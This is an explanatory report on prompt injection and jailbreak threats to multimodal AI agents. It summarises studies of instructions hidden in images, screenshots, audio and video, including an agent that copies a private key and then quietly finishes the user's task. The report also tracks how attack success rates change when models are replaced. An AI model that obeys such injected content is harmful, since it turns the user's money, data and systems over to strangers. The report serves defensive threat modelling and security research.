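# The changing threats to multimodal AI agents, and what continuous security monitoring requires

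## Multimodal agents, threat models and what it means for threats to be non-stationary

A multimodal AI agent is software that takes in text, images, screens or sound and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. An agent reads material written by strangers, some of whom would like to have its permissions. Its owners therefore need a threat model, which is an account of who might attack the agent and how. Engineers write a threat model for the system as it is at the time, but owners later replace the AI model and connect new tools, and attackers learn from their failures. Owners need to know how long a threat model stays accurate and how to tell when it no longer is.

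### The agent loop

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, works with a simple one: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. At its centre is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how the text in front of it continues. The model alone can only produce output. The software around it, the harness, turns that output into actions, and the work goes round in a loop:

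1. The harness assembles a single input from the developers' standing instructions, the user's task, descriptions of the available tools and any notes from memory.
2. The model reads this input and writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this web page".
3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the input, and the model reads the whole again.
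5. The round repeats until the model writes a final answer. The harness may then save notes to memory for later tasks.

Even the list of tools can come from a separate service. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a workflow in which the software requests this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, before passing the combined prompt to the model.

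*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a paper on defences for agents, uses θ for the model's parameters (the numbers set by training), H for the harness, x for the task, m for memory and oⱼ for the agent's observation at step j. Each action depends on θ, H, x, m and every observation so far. An attacker who writes one observation, such as one web page out of twenty, can therefore influence every later action.

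A multimodal model accepts images, sound or video as well as text. An agent built on one can read a photographed receipt or operate a program by looking at the screen. The same ability lets an attacker put instructions in a picture, where people may not notice them. This is called visual prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security foundation OWASP's list of risks, warns that an input can affect a model even if humans can't see it, as long as the model parses it.

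### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. This works because the agent's loop combines everything into one input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Databases handle commands and data differently, so programmers can keep the two permanently separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and advises them to reduce the likelihood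 and impact of attacks.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", objected to people using it for jailbreaking. His definitions, reprinted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two by how the application builds its prompt. Prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model.

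In a threat model, jailbreaks and prompt injections differ mainly in who the adversary is. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in a typical prompt injection, where the adversary is someone else who wrote an email or web page that the model reads. A model that resists one attack may not resist the other. For example, it may refuse every request for help with a weapon but still follow an instruction in a document to send €4,000 to a certain account, because refusal training targets harmful requests and making a payment is ordinary office work.

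Definitions of prompt injection vary. The Frontier Model Forum calls a user's own malicious input "direct" prompt injection and hidden instructions "indirect", while OWASP counts any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which would include most jailbreaks. The narrower sense, instructions in material the agent reads, is the useful one for agents because it covers attackers who have no access to the agent.

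Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated definition of success. The rate depends heavily on whether success means, for example, that the agent repeated the attacker's words or that it completed a payment. It also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%, so two teams could correctly report 1% and 63% for the same agent if one counted single attempts and the other counted attackers who each try 100 times.

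### What a threat model contains

A threat model lists what a system's owners want to protect, who might attack it, which entry points attackers could use, and the assumptions behind the analysis. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system.

Assets are the things worth protecting. Adversaries are the people who might attack them, including what those people can and cannot do. Entry points are the places where an outsider can supply data. Tufts University defines a trust boundary as a logical line between areas of a system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Assumptions are whatever else must be true for the analysis to be right.

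OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling* uses a college library's website as its example. The assets include login details and personal data, and the entry points include the login page and the search page. Under "external dependencies", it lists a Linux web server with the latest security patches, behind a firewall that admits only encrypted traffic. The version number at the top is 1.0, so the analysis applies to one version of one website.

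The idea of a trust boundary is harder to apply to agents. In *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft guide for web applications, Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003) told programmers to assume that data from outside the boundary is malicious and to validate it thoroughly. A program can check that a date field holds a date, but it can't check the meaning of a scanned letter as reliably. Once the letter enters the model's input, it is part of the same input as the company's own instructions. David C therefore puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. An agent's owners can best defend the boundary between the model's tool calls and the systems that carry them out.

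### The invoice agent

An imaginary company receives its suppliers' invoices by email, as scans and photographs. Its agent reads each image and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. It opens the supplier's website in a browser to check those details, keeps notes on each supplier in memory, and drafts a payment. An employee approves or rejects the draft. On the day the company deploys the agent, the threat model might look like this.

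| Part | Entry for the invoice agent | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | The company's money, its mailbox, its suppliers' bank details | A draft moves no money until an employee approves it |
| Adversaries | Fraudsters who pose as suppliers; a dishonest supplier | They can send emails and edit web pages, but cannot alter the model or the harness |
| Entry points | Invoice images and suppliers' websites | No other outside material reaches the model |
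| Trust boundary | Between the agent and the payment system | The agent has permission to draft payments and no permission to send them |
| Model | One named version, which the company has tested | The attack success rate from those tests still holds |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers | The notes come only from genuine invoices |

This assumption about adversaries is standard. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* also rules out tampering with θ or H and gives its adversary a single channel in each scenario: the task x in direct prompt injection, an observation oⱼ in indirect prompt injection, or a memory m that is already bad when the test begins. The test doesn't cover how the memory became bad. Fixing these conditions is sensible for an experiment, but a working agent's θ and H change with every new model and harness update, usually made by its own developers and owners.

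An attack path is a route from an input that an attacker can influence to an action or data that matters. One path here runs from an invoice image to a draft with the wrong bank account. Another runs from a doctored web page to a false note in memory, and then to next month's payments. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorts threats similarly, by the channel an attack enters through and the stage of the agent loop where it appears. On the second path, the attack may appear weeks after it enters.

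### Threats whose odds change

With a pair of dice nobody knows the next roll, but the chance of a double six is 1 in 36 today and will be 1 in 36 next year. The outcomes vary and the odds do not, which is what statisticians mean, roughly, by a stationary process. A threat is non-stationary when its probabilities change over time, so that past measurements need not describe the present. A simple sum over attack paths i at time t helps to keep track of what is changing:

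**loss(t) = Σᵢ rateᵢ(t) × successᵢ(t) × impactᵢ(t)**

Rate is the number of attempts on a path in some period, such as a year. Success is the share of attempts that end in a loss, and impact is the average size of that loss. These quantities come from ordinary risk analysis. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard from an industry consortium, defines risk in terms of the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt becomes a loss, and the magnitude of the loss. Success is similar to an attack success rate but is often lower. If 4% of forged invoices in tests lead to a bad draft, and the employee approves half of those drafts, success on that path is 2%.

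A fixed threat model treats the list of paths and all three terms as constants. Security engineers have long known that these need updating. Meier and colleagues wrote in 2003 that threat modelling should be repeated, because nobody finds every threat in a single pass and because applications change. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* recommends doing it continuously throughout a software project. Agents add the problem that nobody can fix the success term at zero. A programmer who separates commands from data in a database query closes that path for good, however clever later attackers are. The owners of an agent can only reduce the probability that prompt injection succeeds, and a change almost anywhere in the system can alter that probability. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* draws the same contrast between software components, for which formal methods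 can give strong guarantees, and non-deterministic language models, for which comparable guarantees are out of reach.

Different kinds of change move different parts of the sum.

New inputs and tools add paths. The invoice agent has three sources that an attacker might influence (images, web pages and memory) and three kinds of action (drafting a payment, opening a page and writing a note), which gives at most nine pairings. A chat tool that both reads and sends messages would add a fourth source and a fourth kind of action, and raise the maximum to sixteen. Most of the new pairings may be harmless, but somebody has to check them.

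A new model can make attacks more or less likely to succeed, and the effect can differ for each attack path. For example, a model that reads small print better will also read an attacker's small print better.

An attack can do more damage when the agent is more capable. An agent that can carry out longer tasks can do more once an attacker has diverted it, and owners tend to give capable agents wider permissions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with little effect on a tightly confined agent could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

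Attackers change both rate and success. They send more when an attack pays, and they revise what fails.

Some invented figures show how these movements combine. Suppose 100 forged invoices a year reach the agent, 2% succeed, and each success costs €4,000. That path costs €8,000 a year. Ten attempts a year through doctored websites, 5% of them successful at the same cost, bring the total to €10,000. The company then installs a new model, which halves the success rate for forged invoices to 1% but doubles the rate for doctored websites to 10%. Each path now costs €4,000, for a total of €8,000. Next, the company lets the agent take notes from suppliers' emails. Fraudsters try to plant a false note five times a year and succeed 10% of the time. Each success costs €20,000, because one note misdirects many payments, so this path adds €10,000 and raises the total to €18,000. Finally, fraudsters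 find a wording that works on the new model. They send 200 forged invoices a year, and 3% succeed. The invoice path now costs €24,000 and the total is €38,000, but an estimate based on the original threat model would still be €10,000.

The sum is a way to organise the evidence, not a measured law. A company rarely knows how many people tried to attack it, and the sum leaves out any path that nobody has thought of, however large the losses it causes. An average also hides how losses are distributed. The Open Group observes that most losses in information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. A firm that could survive a hundred small thefts may not survive a single large one.

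The terms are not independent either. The Open Group assumes that its risk factors are "independently identically distributed", which means roughly that every observation has the same odds and none affects the others. Over a short period the assumption may do little harm. But the same standard lists the value of the prize, the effort and the risk of capture as influences on whether a person attacks. When attacks succeed more often, each theft takes less effort, so people should attempt more of them. An update that weakens an agent can therefore increase both the number of attacks and the share that succeed.

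The Open Group and David C also differ on how much weight to give averages. The Open Group criticises analysts who look only at the worst case, because they replace probability with possibility. David C tells designers to measure the impact of prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C's approach seems safer when the probability of success is poorly known or changes quickly. It amounts to setting that probability to 1 in the sum, which gives an upper limit that depends on the number of attempts and the agent's permissions. For the invoice agent, an attacker with direct access to the payment tool could still only write drafts for an employee to check. If the company later lets the agent pay small invoices unattended, the limit rises immediately, even if the model's test results stay the same.

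## How images, screens and sound carry attacks

Suppose the invoice company starts checking its suppliers' emails before the agent reads them. It runs each message through a text filter, extracts the words from attached scans with optical character recognition (OCR), and asks an employee to look at the pictures. An attacker now needs content that the model reads but these checks miss. Every added type of input makes such content easier to find, because the filter, the OCR program, the employee and the model all receive different versions of the same material.

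### Words that people and scanners miss

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, to save computation. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can prepare a picture that looks ordinary at full size but shows words once shrunk. Researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits used such images to extract users' data from several products, including Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

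*Chameleon* (2025) tested this kind of attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fixed images succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, and images that the attack software revised after each response succeeded 84.5% of the time. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) notes that researchers had tested most visual attacks at a single image size, and it treats the resizing step as something an attacker can exploit. Resizing often happens in the harness, so a harness update could enable or block these attacks even if the model stays the same. One sensible precaution is to give both the employee and the filter the shrunken image that the model will receive.

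Faint text is a simpler attack, and its success depends on the model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added a line of text to scanned documents and lowered its contrast until it almost blended into the page. Lowering the contrast cut the attack success rate from 47% to 0% on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With very small text, the rate was 76% on Gemini and 5% to 7% on the other two.

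Defenses that use OCR offer only limited protection. The same researchers had a smaller model extract the text from each image, remove anything that looked like an injection, and pass the rest to the main model. The attack still worked 38% of the time on GPT-5.5, 19% on Claude and 46% on Gemini, because the main model also received the original image, which still contained the attacker's text. Passing on all the extracted text, with a warning before and after it, reduced the rates to 21%, 6% and 5%, respectively.

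### What an attacker needs to know about the model

Visual attacks on agents come in three main kinds, although an attacker can combine them.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker puts in view | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Words in an image, which may be small, faint or hidden until the image shrinks | None for a fixed message; repeated queries to refine it |
| Deceptive interface elements | A forged alert or button, or a lure that looks like ordinary app content | None, though it helps to know the agent's task |
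| Optimised pixels | A pattern computed to make the model produce a chosen output | Usually the parameters of the model or a close relative |

To optimise pixels, an attacker calculates how a slight change to each one would alter the probability of the desired output, adjusts the image, and repeats this thousands of times. The calculation requires the model's parameters. Anyone can download these for an open-weight model, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. To attack a private model, the attacker can optimise the image on other models and hope that it also works on the private one.

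### Old attacks can fail while the channel stays open

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested whether an image alone could divert a commercial model from a real task. In their setup, a user asks a specific question about a scanned document, and the attacker controls only the image and can't see inside the model. They used 100 such questions in each of two scenarios. In the first, the model was given private facts about an invented person and instructed not to reveal them, and the attack succeeded if the model disclosed a chosen fact. In the second, the model had a tool that the user's question didn't require. The attack succeeded only if the model called the tool in the correct format with exactly the attacker's arguments, so announcing the call without making it did not count.

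Earlier attacks did much worse than the new method. Two methods that optimised pixels on other models scored 0% on all six models tested, and a third such method never exceeded 10%. Writing the attacker's instructions into the image in plain language reached at most 18% on the commercial models.

| Model | Tool call, plain written instructions | Tool call, Repeat-After-Me | Private fact, Repeat-After-Me |
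|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open-weight) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open-weight) | 1% | 85% | 82% |

The researchers suggest that pixel attacks transfer so poorly because they must produce a specific output from a very large set of possibilities. An image classifier chooses from K fixed labels, so a small change to the image may be enough to change its answer. A language model with a vocabulary of N tokens has Nᴸ possible outputs of length L, and a tool call fails if even one argument is wrong. Plain written instructions can instead fail if the model treats them as part of the document it is describing.

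Repeat-After-Me puts the beginning of the attacker's desired answer in the image, rather than trying to persuade the model to take on a new task. The model tends to continue from there, often while also answering the user's question. This technique alone raised the average success rate for tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7%. A second language model then rewrites the text and a third scores the target model's responses, for up to 50 rounds of 32 attempts.

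Repeated attempts matter most against the most resistant models. On both GPT-5.5 and Claude, the new idea combined with a library of previously successful wordings had a success rate of only 6%, which revision raised to 47%. The 47% is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 1,600 attempts succeeded, not the chance that a single malicious invoice works. However, an attacker can refine images against one model and then use them on another. Images refined against Claude produced the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

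A company that tested its agent only with the older attacks would have recorded success rates near zero and might have stopped worrying about images. But those rates applied only to the attacks tested, and the model was still reading instructions from images. Some of the older methods had worked on commercial models in their original papers, often with easier goals. Chen, Tsai and colleagues changed both the models and the goals, so their comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the attacks ageing and how much from the change in goals.

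Adding an image can also make a failed text attack succeed. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a public channel on the chat service Discord. Its standing instructions tell the model not to obey outsiders' messages. The attacker's goal was to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files, which it loads at every launch. Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini. Adding an image raised those rates to 90% and 100%. The researchers then sent one image and one message to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script. This single demonstration shows that the attack can work on a real agent, but not how often it would.

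None of the defences the researchers tried protected all three commercial models. Halving an image's resolution and enlarging it again cut the attack success rate to 4% on GPT-5.5 but left it at 57% on Gemini. Instructing the models to ignore tool requests inside images cut the rate from 85% to 18% on Gemini, but only from 47% to 46% on GPT-5.5. The researchers didn't revise their images to beat these defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

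These experiments put the image in the user's message. They did not test images returned by tool calls, which is how the invoice agent would normally receive screenshots from its browser. The researchers expect the attack to be weaker in that case because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

### Forged alerts and ordinary-looking posts

An agent that works through a screen has to judge which parts belong to the app and which parts strangers wrote. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mobile apps in *MIRAGE*. Their software replaced reviews, comments or profile text in 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok, with lures in the app's own style, producing 1,111 test images. For example, a shopper's agent looking for reviews of battery life might find one that nudges it to add the product to the basket.

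The attacks succeeded against all five agents, at rates between 23.0% and 30.2%. The choice of model made less difference than the app or the attacker's goal. Averaged over the five agents, the success rate ranged from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, where user-written text fills more of the screen. Lures that resembled routine guidance, such as a request to wait, succeeded up to 88% of the time, while attempts to trigger a long press or a back gesture mostly failed.

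Model size does not reliably predict vulnerability either. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were more susceptible to attacks using text in images, apparently because they followed instructions better. Guo and colleagues found the opposite within the Qwen3-VL family, where the attack success rate fell from 28.9% on the smallest model to 23.0% on the largest.

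They also tested whether more realistic fakes worked better. Across 200 images, the correlation between realism and success was −0.03, effectively zero. They conclude that a filter for visual quality can't reliably stop these attacks. The results from a simple classifier support this, since it caught 58.7% of the altered screenshots but also flagged 36.5% of the genuine ones. However, their software had already rejected images with serious flaws, so the correlation covers only fakes that looked fairly good and doesn't show that crude ones would work equally well.

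The 23% to 30% range also calls for caution, because each test consisted of one screenshot and one predicted action. There was no matching test on clean screenshots either, so some of the "successes" may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the attacker's aim.

*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) first tested nine models without attacks, and they completed 84% of tasks on average. It then inserted forged alerts, permission requests and official-looking notices into 1,083 recorded tasks. On average, these attacks succeeded 43% of the time on websites, 49% on documents, 51% on phones and 64% on desktop screens. Rates varied widely between models. On desktop tasks, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision followed the forgery 14% of the time, while GLM-4.6V followed it 85% of the time.

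The agents' standing instructions, some of which were to handle urgent alerts at once or to trust prompts on the screen, partly explain these high rates. When the researchers removed this advice and told the agents to treat what they saw as evidence for the task, the average attack success rate fell only slightly, from 55.2% to 50.6%. An instruction to refuse malicious activity, which took priority over everything after it, cut the rate to 19.5%. Prompts therefore help, but they don't give the model a way to identify the source of a dialog box.

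For screen tasks, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model chose a point inside the forged button. They didn't check whether anything happened afterwards. A broader score also counted cases where the model accepted the attacker's instruction or abandoned its task without hitting the button. On desktop tasks, attacks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded 43% of the time by the first measure and 79% by the second. Some of the difference came from poor aim. In one case, a model wrote that it would press the attacker's "authorize" button and then gave coordinates outside it. A company that counted such a miss as resistance would overestimate its agent's security, because the agent could hit the button on another attempt.

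The benchmark also gives its attacker considerable control over the screen. A web page can show a fake system alert inside the browser window, but an outsider would need another way to place one over a desktop program.

### From the model's output to completed harm

Optimised pixels can be very effective when the attacker has the model's parameters. A second paper called *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to a square of about 300 by 300 pixels on a trusted website, such as an advertisement or a merchant's product picture. The researchers optimised the square's contents against open-weight models on 163 web tasks. With SeeAct, a web agent that first describes its next action and then matches the description to an element on the page, the attack controlled the description at least 95% of the time. It controlled both steps 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the model.

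The altered pictures contained no added words. Thirty people compared them with screenshots from other attacks and picked the MIRAGE version as the malicious one in only 22 of 300 comparisons. But most of the other screenshots had visible text or pop-ups, so the test shows only that MIRAGE was less conspicuous than those. People might still notice the altered picture on its own. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs the model's parameters, which limits its use against closed models. This fits the poor transfer that Chen, Tsai and colleagues measured.

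These rates still describe what an agent chose to do on recorded pages. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, followed attacks through to the computer itself. They placed an optimised picture on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless jobs that involved visiting those pages. The attacker wanted the agent to open a terminal and run a command that would, for example, copy a private key, change a settings file or stop a service. Fifteen such aims, two kinds of page and four harmless jobs made 120 cases for each of five open models, or 600 in all. The researchers measured success at three points:

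| Stage | What counts as success | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model produces the attacker's target text | 507 of 600 | 84.5% |
| Accepted action | The harness's parser recognises the output as the target action | 282 of 600 | 47.0% |
| Changed environment | A check of the computer confirms the intended effect | 122 of 600 | 20.3% |

The parser is the part of the harness that turns the model's text into a click or a command. Many attacks failed there because the model wrote an explanation or a broken fragment instead of a usable action. Others failed later because the agent typed into the wrong window or performed steps in the wrong order. The setting also changed between the first two rows. The researchers measured model output on stored screenshots and the later stages on live pages, where cropping, compression and small layout changes altered the image.

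A company that used the first figure as the success rate in its loss estimate would overstate completed attacks about fourfold. The error would be larger for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which produced the attacker's text in every case but never changed anything on the computer. The invoice agent has a fourth stage, because an employee must approve the payment.

The lower figure, however, depends on the whole system. Most of the drop came from the agents' own errors rather than from any designed defence. A more dependable agent might complete more of the attacks, although the evidence is mixed. Qwen3.5-4B carried out the attacker's aim in 55.8% of cases, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B did so in 14.2%. In one successful attack, the agent copied the file and then returned to the user's task, so the user could have seen the task finished and suspected nothing.

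The attack was also fragile. The researchers had trained each picture on the model it later attacked, for one fixed position on the page. In a separate test, one picture worked in 11 of 12 attempts at that position and in none of 96 at eight others. A website redesign could therefore stop that picture from working until the attacker trained another.

### Sound and video

Older voice assistants turned speech into text before passing it to a language model, which let a text filter check the transcript. Newer audio models process the sound directly, so a company that switches to one may lose this check without noticing.

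Most research on attacking audio models concerns jailbreaks, but audio could also carry a prompt injection, in a doctored recording, a video's soundtrack or another participant's voice in an online meeting. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, and the user may hear the audio. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, optimised changes to audio under these conditions and shaped them to sound like a room's echo. They tested 13 models on six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing the user's request to misusing tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests not used to train the attack.

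The attack requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one. Attackers can sometimes meet this requirement for commercial products, because some companies sell voice agents built on models whose weights they have also published in some form. Using audio prepared on their own computers, the researchers got commercial agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download malicious files and send users' information by email. They reported the weaknesses to both companies.

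These results are serious, but the evidence is limited. Chen, Wang and colleagues found only one earlier study of prompt injection through sound, which covered a few cases on two models and used audible changes. The resizing problem may also have an equivalent in audio. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, lists audio transformations among the processing steps that attackers could exploit, but gives no success rates.

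Evidence on video agents is thinner still. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) infers the danger from image attacks, because software can split a video into still frames. MMA-SafetyBench provides some direct evidence. Placing a forged alert in the last frame the model retrieved had an average success rate of 69%, the highest of the five settings tested. But the 191 tests used only 13 videos, the agent's standing instructions told it to prioritize administrative requirements, and success meant a corrupted answer, such as a malicious link in place of the requested information.

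Other video research covers different threats. *SceneJail* (2026) is about jailbreaks delivered through video, and *VidDoS* (2026) is about denial of service, meaning attacks that tie up a system so that it stops being useful. *VidDoS* also reports that video models sample and combine frames, which dilutes faint pixel changes spread across the picture. Its attack gets around this by repeating a concentrated patch in the same place in every frame. For injection, this means that optimised pixels that work on a still image may fail on video, while readable words in a single frame can still get through if the model samples that frame. Nobody has yet published a count of attacks on video agents that ended in a confirmed change to a real system, as AgentHijack does for screens. Owners who connect a video feed can add this path to their threat model, but they have little basis for quantifying the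 risk.

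## What changes when the model is replaced

Suppose the invoice company moves its agent to the developer's latest model but keeps the same harness, tools, stored notes and suppliers. Only θ, the model's parameters, changes. The attack success rates in the company's threat model were measured on the old parameters and may no longer hold.

A developer may update a model and keep its name, so the change can be easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, is a safety report on an October update to two models, with sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection.

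### Why attack success can rise or fall

Developers often adjust how readily a model refuses, and they face commercial pressure to refuse less because users dislike models that turn down harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said that the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's but blocked fewer requests unnecessarily, as Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. A developer that reduces refusals too far will release a model that also answers more harmful requests. This risk matters more for jailbreaks than for prompt injection.

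Better instruction following can make an agent easier to hijack. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in emails, documents and database records that an agent would read during 87 tasks averaging about 16 steps. The small model Qwen3-4B resisted five of the six types of attack better than the larger Qwen3-8B. But it completed only 34% to 41% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 55% to 66% for the larger model. Mou and colleagues attribute the smaller model's resistance to weak instruction following. Replacing such a model with a more competent one would get more work done but might lose some of that resistance.

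Better image reading has a similar drawback. An agent that resisted instructions in very small text only because its old model couldn't read them would lose that protection after an upgrade, unless the developer had also trained the new model to ignore instructions in images.

Safety training helps the owner, but its effects are hard to predict. Mou and colleagues varied the training and kept the tests the same. Fine-tuning on worked examples cut the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 36% to 23%, but raised it on Qwen3-4B from 25% to 30%. Their full method also rewarded the models for finishing the user's task and penalised them for obeying planted instructions. This lowered the rates to 18% and 23% respectively, and both models completed more of their users' tasks than before.

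### Jailbreaks across versions

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 harmful prompts to two generations of models from four families. Half the prompts combined an image with text, and the other half were text-only equivalents. People then made 82,256 ratings of how harmful the responses were. From the older generation to the newer, the attack success rate rose for GPT and Claude and fell for Pixtral and Qwen.

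| Older model → newer model | All prompts | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

These rates come from the paper's appendix, and they match the changes that Ford and colleagues state in the main text: up 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, down 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. However, their results section gives different rates for the older models. GPT-4o is at 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text alone, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 is below 3% on both. If those figures were correct, the rate would have risen by about 21 points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude, and Qwen would not have improved. The increases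 for GPT and Claude appear in both sets of figures, but their size is uncertain.

Changes in refusal rates explain at least part of the pattern. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, while Qwen Omni refused somewhat more often than Qwen VL Plus. But Claude had the highest refusal rate in both generations, and Ford and colleagues give this as the main reason for its low harm scores.

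The results for GPT also show that an overall rate can hide a change in the results for one kind of input. GPT-5 resisted text-only prompts slightly better than GPT-4o did, but its rate on prompts with images tripled. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 interpreted the images better and so identified more of what the harmful requests were asking for. Ford and colleagues could not test this because they had access only to the models' outputs.

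Several features of the study limit what an agent's owner can learn from it. Each test was one prompt and one response, with no tools, so the study measured jailbreaks, not agent hijacking. Seventeen people rated the older models' responses and twelve rated the newer ones', so some of the change may come from differences between the raters, although the statistical analysis was meant to adjust for these. Pixtral Large is larger than Pixtral 12B as well as newer. All three researchers work for Appen, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and would benefit if those developers tested more often.

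In a more recent study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used software to attack three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. In the persuasion attack, another language model rewrote each request once to make it sound legitimate. In the tree search, the attacking model tried several wordings, kept the promising ones and revised them in response to the target's answers. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the response as harmful.

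Across both attacks, the success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. But the models also differed in how often they returned an empty response. Empty responses can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates without them.

| Attack and attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
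| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are harmful. For tree search, dividing the first row by the second gives the share of attempts answered, which is about 84% for Opus 4.8 and about 52% for Fable 5. This difference accounts for nearly all of Fable 5's advantage on that attack. If a later version of Fable 5 answered as often as Opus 4.8, its attack success rate would rise to about 8% even if its answers were no more harmful on average. For persuasion, the differences between the models remain after adjusting for how often they answer.

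The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious confound because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using a newer attacking model. A better attacker would raise the success rate on Fable 5.1 even if both Fable models were equally resistant. Franco argues that this can't explain everything, because a stronger attacker should have affected the persuasion and tree-search attacks about equally. Franco says the gap on answered tree-search attempts was "exactly zero", but Franco's table shows a small gap, 9.74% versus 12.07%. The assumption of an equal effect is also doubtful. The persuasion attack gives the attacker one attempt without feedback, so its success may depend more on how well the attacking model writes.

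Franco has a stronger argument from requests related to child safety, where the success rate of tree search fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. A better attacker wouldn't cause that drop, so the model had probably changed, at least for those requests. Franco considers the direction of the overall change defensible, but not its exact size. Even the direction is uncertain until someone retests Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

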